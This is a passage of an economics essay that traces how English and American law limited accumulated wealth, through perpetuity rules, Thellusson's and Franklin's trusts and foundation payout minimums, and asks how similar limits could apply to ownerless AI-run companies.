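The third row assumes that the tax gives credit for any dividend, whoever receives it. The capital tax gives the firm no reason to pay people, so all of its benefit comes from how the government uses the revenue. The capital tax also doesn't rise with returns and is due even in a year of losses. The firm can still move its capital abroad, although data centers are harder to move than money.

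The tax authority would also have to value the capital every year. For a listed company it could start from the share price, but an ownerless company has no shares, so officials would have to estimate the value of chips that depreciate quickly and software that nobody has offered to buy.

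## How has the law limited wealth that is never spent?

English and American law began limiting the accumulation of wealth long before any government taxed retained profit. The limits applied to trusts, in which trustees hold assets for other people on terms that a founder sets. The rule against perpetuities restricts how long a founder can leave the future ownership of the property uncertain. A separate rule restricts how long trustees can add income to the fund instead of paying it out.

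### The rule against perpetuities

English judges developed the rule against perpetuities in the late seventeenth century. In its traditional form, a gift is valid only if it is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when it was made.

The official notes to England's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* use the example of a will that leaves money to the first of a person's children to become a doctor. Suppose the parent, Anna, has no children who are doctors yet. She might have another child after the will takes effect and die a year later, and that child might qualify at 27, more than 21 years after Anna's death. Because this could happen, the gift was void from the start, even if Anna's eldest daughter was about to finish medical school. A gift to the first child to reach 21 was valid, since none of Anna's children could reach that age more than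 21 years after she died.

The rule kept property from being tied up by people who could not foresee how their descendants would need to use it. But it did not restrict what trustees did with the income in the meantime. Parliament addressed that only in response to one rich man's will.

### Peter Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant and banker, died in 1797. He left legacies to his wife and children and put the rest of his fortune, about £600,000, in trust. The trustees had to use the income to buy more land until his three sons and six grandsons, including two still in the womb, had all died. Then the eldest male descendant of each son would receive a third.

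The lowest forecast reported in court was that the fund would exceed £19 million after 70 years at 5 percent interest, according to the Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010). *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff, 2005) cites a forecast of up to £38.4 million. People feared that a private fortune of that size could threaten the power of the Crown.

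Thellusson's family went to court to break the trust. In 1799 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Loughborough, called the will "unkind" and "illiberal" but found it lawful, because the trust would end within the period that the rule against perpetuities allowed. The House of Lords agreed in 1805. By then Loughborough had persuaded Parliament to pass the Accumulations Act 1800, which barred similar trusts. Under the Act, trustees could accumulate income only during the founder's life, for 21 years after the founder's death, or during the childhood of certain people, such as those who would otherwise have received the income.

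The Act didn't apply to Thellusson's own will, so his trust ran for its full term. The last of the nine men died in 1856. Three years later, the fund held little more than half a million pounds, less than it had started with.

At 5 percent a year, £600,000 would have grown to about £10.7 million by 1856. Legal costs explain part of the shortfall. The Scottish Law Commission cites an estimate that the litigation produced more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000. But even paying that whole bill on the first day would have lowered the final sum by only about £2.7 million. Most of the shortfall must have come from poor returns, other costs, or income that the trustees never reinvested.

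### Franklin's two centuries

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5 percent to young married craftsmen. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century, when the fund would reach £4,061,000.

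Boston spent $322,490 from its fund in 1893. When the trust ended in 1991, it held $4,646,613, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993). Philadelphia's fund held only about $2 million in 1990. Billy Penn (2023), a local news site, attributes the difference to management.

How far the funds fell short of Franklin's target depends on the exchange rate. A column in BenefitsPRO (2017) puts the shortfall at nearly 33 percent for Boston and almost 70 percent for Philadelphia, apparently by converting pounds at a modern rate. But it values the original £2,000 at about $9,000, which implies an older rate. At that rate, the target was about $18 million for each city, so Boston fell short by three quarters and Philadelphia by almost nine tenths.

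Boston's fund grew about a thousandfold over two centuries, while the American economy, measured in current dollars, grew well over ten-thousandfold. Spending most of the money in 1893 explains only part of this gap. Without that spending, the fund might have ended about four times as large, but it would still have grown less than the economy.

### Holdeen's thousand-year trusts

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, believed that governments should live on investment income instead of taxes. Between 1945 and 1955 he created five trusts for the state of Pennsylvania, each meant to last between 500 and 1,000 years. One would have ended in 2444. Each year it had to pay a share of its income to a church organization, the Unitarian Universalist Association, and reinvest the rest. The share started at one five-hundredth after the first year and rose by one five-hundredth every year.

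At a steady return of 5 percent, compounded continuously, each dollar in that trust would have become about $270,000 by 2444, or $72 billion if the trust had paid out nothing. Marginal Revolution's *The magic of compound interest* (2011) quotes a 1961 warning in The New York Times that another of Holdeen's trusts "could ultimately shatter the nation's financial structure". The post adds that such a trust could become enormous and still be small compared with the economy, if the economy grew about as fast.

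A Pennsylvania court declared the accumulation of income in Holdeen's trusts void. The rules for private trusts don't apply to charitable ones, but American courts allow a charity to accumulate income only for a reasonable time. Pennsylvania's judges had already rejected a 400-year plan because leaving money unspent for so long served no charitable purpose. In the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Trust of Holdeen* (1979), both sides accepted that Holdeen's plan was also unlawful and disagreed only about who should get the income that the trustees had already kept. By one estimate, the trusts had grown to more than $12 million.

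Holdeen had foreseen that he might lose and had directed that any income the trustees couldn't lawfully accumulate go to the church organization. The court followed that instruction for both past and future income. It said the delay had been so long because no interested party had raised the matter earlier. The trustees had been accumulating income unlawfully since 1945, which suggests that a limit on accumulation works only if somebody who stands to gain from it goes to court.

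### Would such forecasts fail again?

These funds fell short partly because of costs. In 2004, a Chicago trust company charged $28,500 a year to manage a $3 million trust, or 0.95 percent. Over 200 years, a fund earning 5 percent a year would end up 84 percent smaller with that fee than without it. The United States also taxes a trust's undistributed income more heavily than most people's income. Until recently, the law encouraged trustees to buy safe bonds and mortgages instead of shares. Franklin's instructions became even more outdated. Boston made its last loan to a craftsman around 1886, because few apprentices were left.

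Sitkoff concludes that fears about accumulation were misplaced, and endorses the law professor Jonathan Macey's argument that a trust can concentrate wealth only if it earns more than all other investments. I think this argument is wrong because it leaves out spending. A trust that spends nothing outgrows people who earn the same return but spend 3 percent of their wealth a year. Fees, taxes and cautious investing would cancel this advantage only if they lowered the trust's annual return by 3 percentage points more than they lowered everyone else's. They evidently lowered the return of Thellusson's trust by more than that, but an AI trustee might work for much lower fees and invest as well as anybody.

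Britain's National Fund shows that a fund can compound well for a long time. A banker gave £500,000 in 1927 to pay off the national debt once the fund was large enough. By 2023 it had reached £600 million, according to Schofield Sweeney's *National debt reduced by £600 million in Court of Appeal ruling* (2023). It grew about 7.7 percent a year, ignoring any later gifts. But by then the debt was £2.3 trillion, almost 4,000 times as large as the fund. The Court of Appeal let the Treasury have the money.

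Governments had also tried to claim Franklin's fund early. In 1958, Massachusetts passed a law to end the trust and give the money to a technical school, partly because the country wanted more technicians to compete with the Soviet Union. The state's highest court blocked this. A 1977 bill would have promised the money to Boston University, but the judges advised in 1978 that it would be unconstitutional. Courts can therefore protect an accumulating fund from politicians as well as break one up.

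### How the limits were loosened

Many American states have since abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts, mainly because of a 1986 change in federal tax. Congress taxed wealth that skips a generation but exempted an initial amount, then about $1 million per person. A family that puts the exempt money in a trust can avoid taxes on inheritance for as long as state law lets the trust last. *From Here to Eternity* (2011) notes that Wisconsin, South Dakota and Idaho already allowed perpetual trusts before 1986, but that few people had a reason to create them. This suggests that rich people cared more about saving tax than about controlling the distant future.

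By 2005, twenty states had abolished the rule. Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach found that abolition increased a state's trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or 20 percent. Roughly $100 billion had moved to these states by 2003, about a tenth of all the trust assets that institutions reported. The money went only to states that didn't tax the income of trusts from elsewhere. They couldn't tell how much of the money was in perpetual trusts. Most of it presumably came from other states, so the study measures how easily wealth moves and doesn't show how fast it accumulates.

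Several of these states also dropped their limits on accumulating income. But lawyers usually write perpetual trusts to allow trustees to keep income rather than require it. A family member who wants cash can press the trustees for it, and ask a court to step in if they refuse unreasonably. These trusts also exist to benefit people, so their assets are still human wealth. In 2004, a Texas court rejected a will that would have accumulated income for 346 years to give every American adult a million-dollar trust fund. It held that this was not a charitable purpose, so the rule against perpetuities applied. Sitkoff adds that the gift would fail even in a state without that rule, because a private trust needs beneficiaries whom a court can identify.

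England took a middle course with the 2009 Act, which set a single period of 125 years for new trusts and let most of them accumulate income throughout it. Charities can still generally accumulate income for only 21 years. This exception matters because a charity is the kind of holder that might never spend its wealth.

### Why companies were never covered

A company can last forever and keep all its profit without breaking either rule. The rule against perpetuities applies when nobody yet knows who will own something. A company already owns its factories, and its shareholders already own their shares and can sell them. When a company keeps its profit, the decision is made by living directors rather than a dead founder, and a later board can reverse it.

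The rule can still apply to a trust that owns a company's shares. The British business department, then called BIS, considered lifting the 125-year limit for trusts that hold shares for employees, so that these trusts could own their companies permanently.

The reasons for exempting companies from these rules don't hold for a company without owners. If a founder sets up a company without members, tells its software to reinvest everything and then resigns, the founder's instructions control the money much as Thellusson's will did, and no shareholder can change them. But neither rule would apply, because the company owns its assets outright.

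### A minimum rate of spending

American law lets private foundations exist forever but requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their investment assets each year. Grants and reasonable running costs count. A foundation that spends too little owes a tax on the shortfall. It can ask to count money it sets aside for a large project, as a museum did in the 1973 case *Hermann Trust* when it wanted to buy land and put up a building within five years. A foundation can also meet the requirement by giving to a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity and has no spending minimum of its own.

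The requirement depends on a foundation's assets, not its income. At a 5 percent return, the requirement takes all the income and the foundation stops growing. At a 30 percent return, it takes a sixth of the income, and the foundation still doubles about every three years. This is why Trammell and Patel expect the minimum to become "close to meaningless" unless lawmakers raise it.

Trammell and Patel suggest a spending minimum for individuals too, either each year or over a lifetime through a cap on inheritances. Suppose a man with $10 million earns 20 percent, or $2 million, and the law requires him to spend 15 percent of his wealth, or $1.5 million. If he spends only $600,000, the government takes the remaining $900,000, and he can save $500,000. Trammell and Patel call this a clumsy 100 percent tax on saving above a certain level, but think not having to call it a tax might help.

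They aim to stop the thriftiest people from outgrowing everyone else. A rule that applied only to people would reduce the human share of wealth, because it would force them to save less while AI-held wealth kept compounding. To protect that share, the minimum would have to apply to AI-held funds instead.

Before applying a spending requirement to a company, lawmakers would have to decide what counts as spending. As with a tax on retained profit, new data centers and payments to other ownerless companies shouldn't count. If only transfers to people count, the requirement works like the yearly levy in the growth formulas, so it protects the human share of wealth only if people save the money.

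A fixed payout percentage would become too low if returns rose. Lawmakers could instead tie the payout to the growth of human wealth. If human wealth grew by 6 percent last year and an AI-held fund grew by 10 percent, the fund would have to pay out the difference. Its share of wealth could then barely rise, whatever its return. Firms with human shareholders wouldn't need such a rule.

### The case against

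A spending requirement would probably slow growth. In an automated economy where capital earns 20 percent a year and owners reinvest 90 percent of their income, the economy grows by 18 percent a year. If a spending rule cut reinvestment to 70 percent, growth would fall to 14 percent. After twenty years, the economy would be about half as large as it would have been without the rule. The loss would be smaller if the people who received the money saved it.

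Owners could also disguise investment as spending. Trammell and Patel give the example of research and development. A fund required to spend 5 percent could commission research from a laboratory that later sold it better chips. Officials would have to judge every such purchase, and an AI manager could devise new ones faster than officials could review them.

The remaining objection is that owners would move their wealth elsewhere. The owners of the $100 billion that Sitkoff and Schanzenbach traced moved it for a modest tax advantage, and often needed to do little more than appoint a trustee in another state. Factories move more slowly, but once production needs no workers, owners can build new ones almost anywhere, possibly even in international waters or space.

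Large countries have sometimes forced small ones to cooperate. In 2010, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America if they didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its bank secrecy. The threat worked because the banks needed the American market. Trammell and Patel warn that in a fast-growing automated economy, the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow all the others combined and would then have little to fear from their sanctions.
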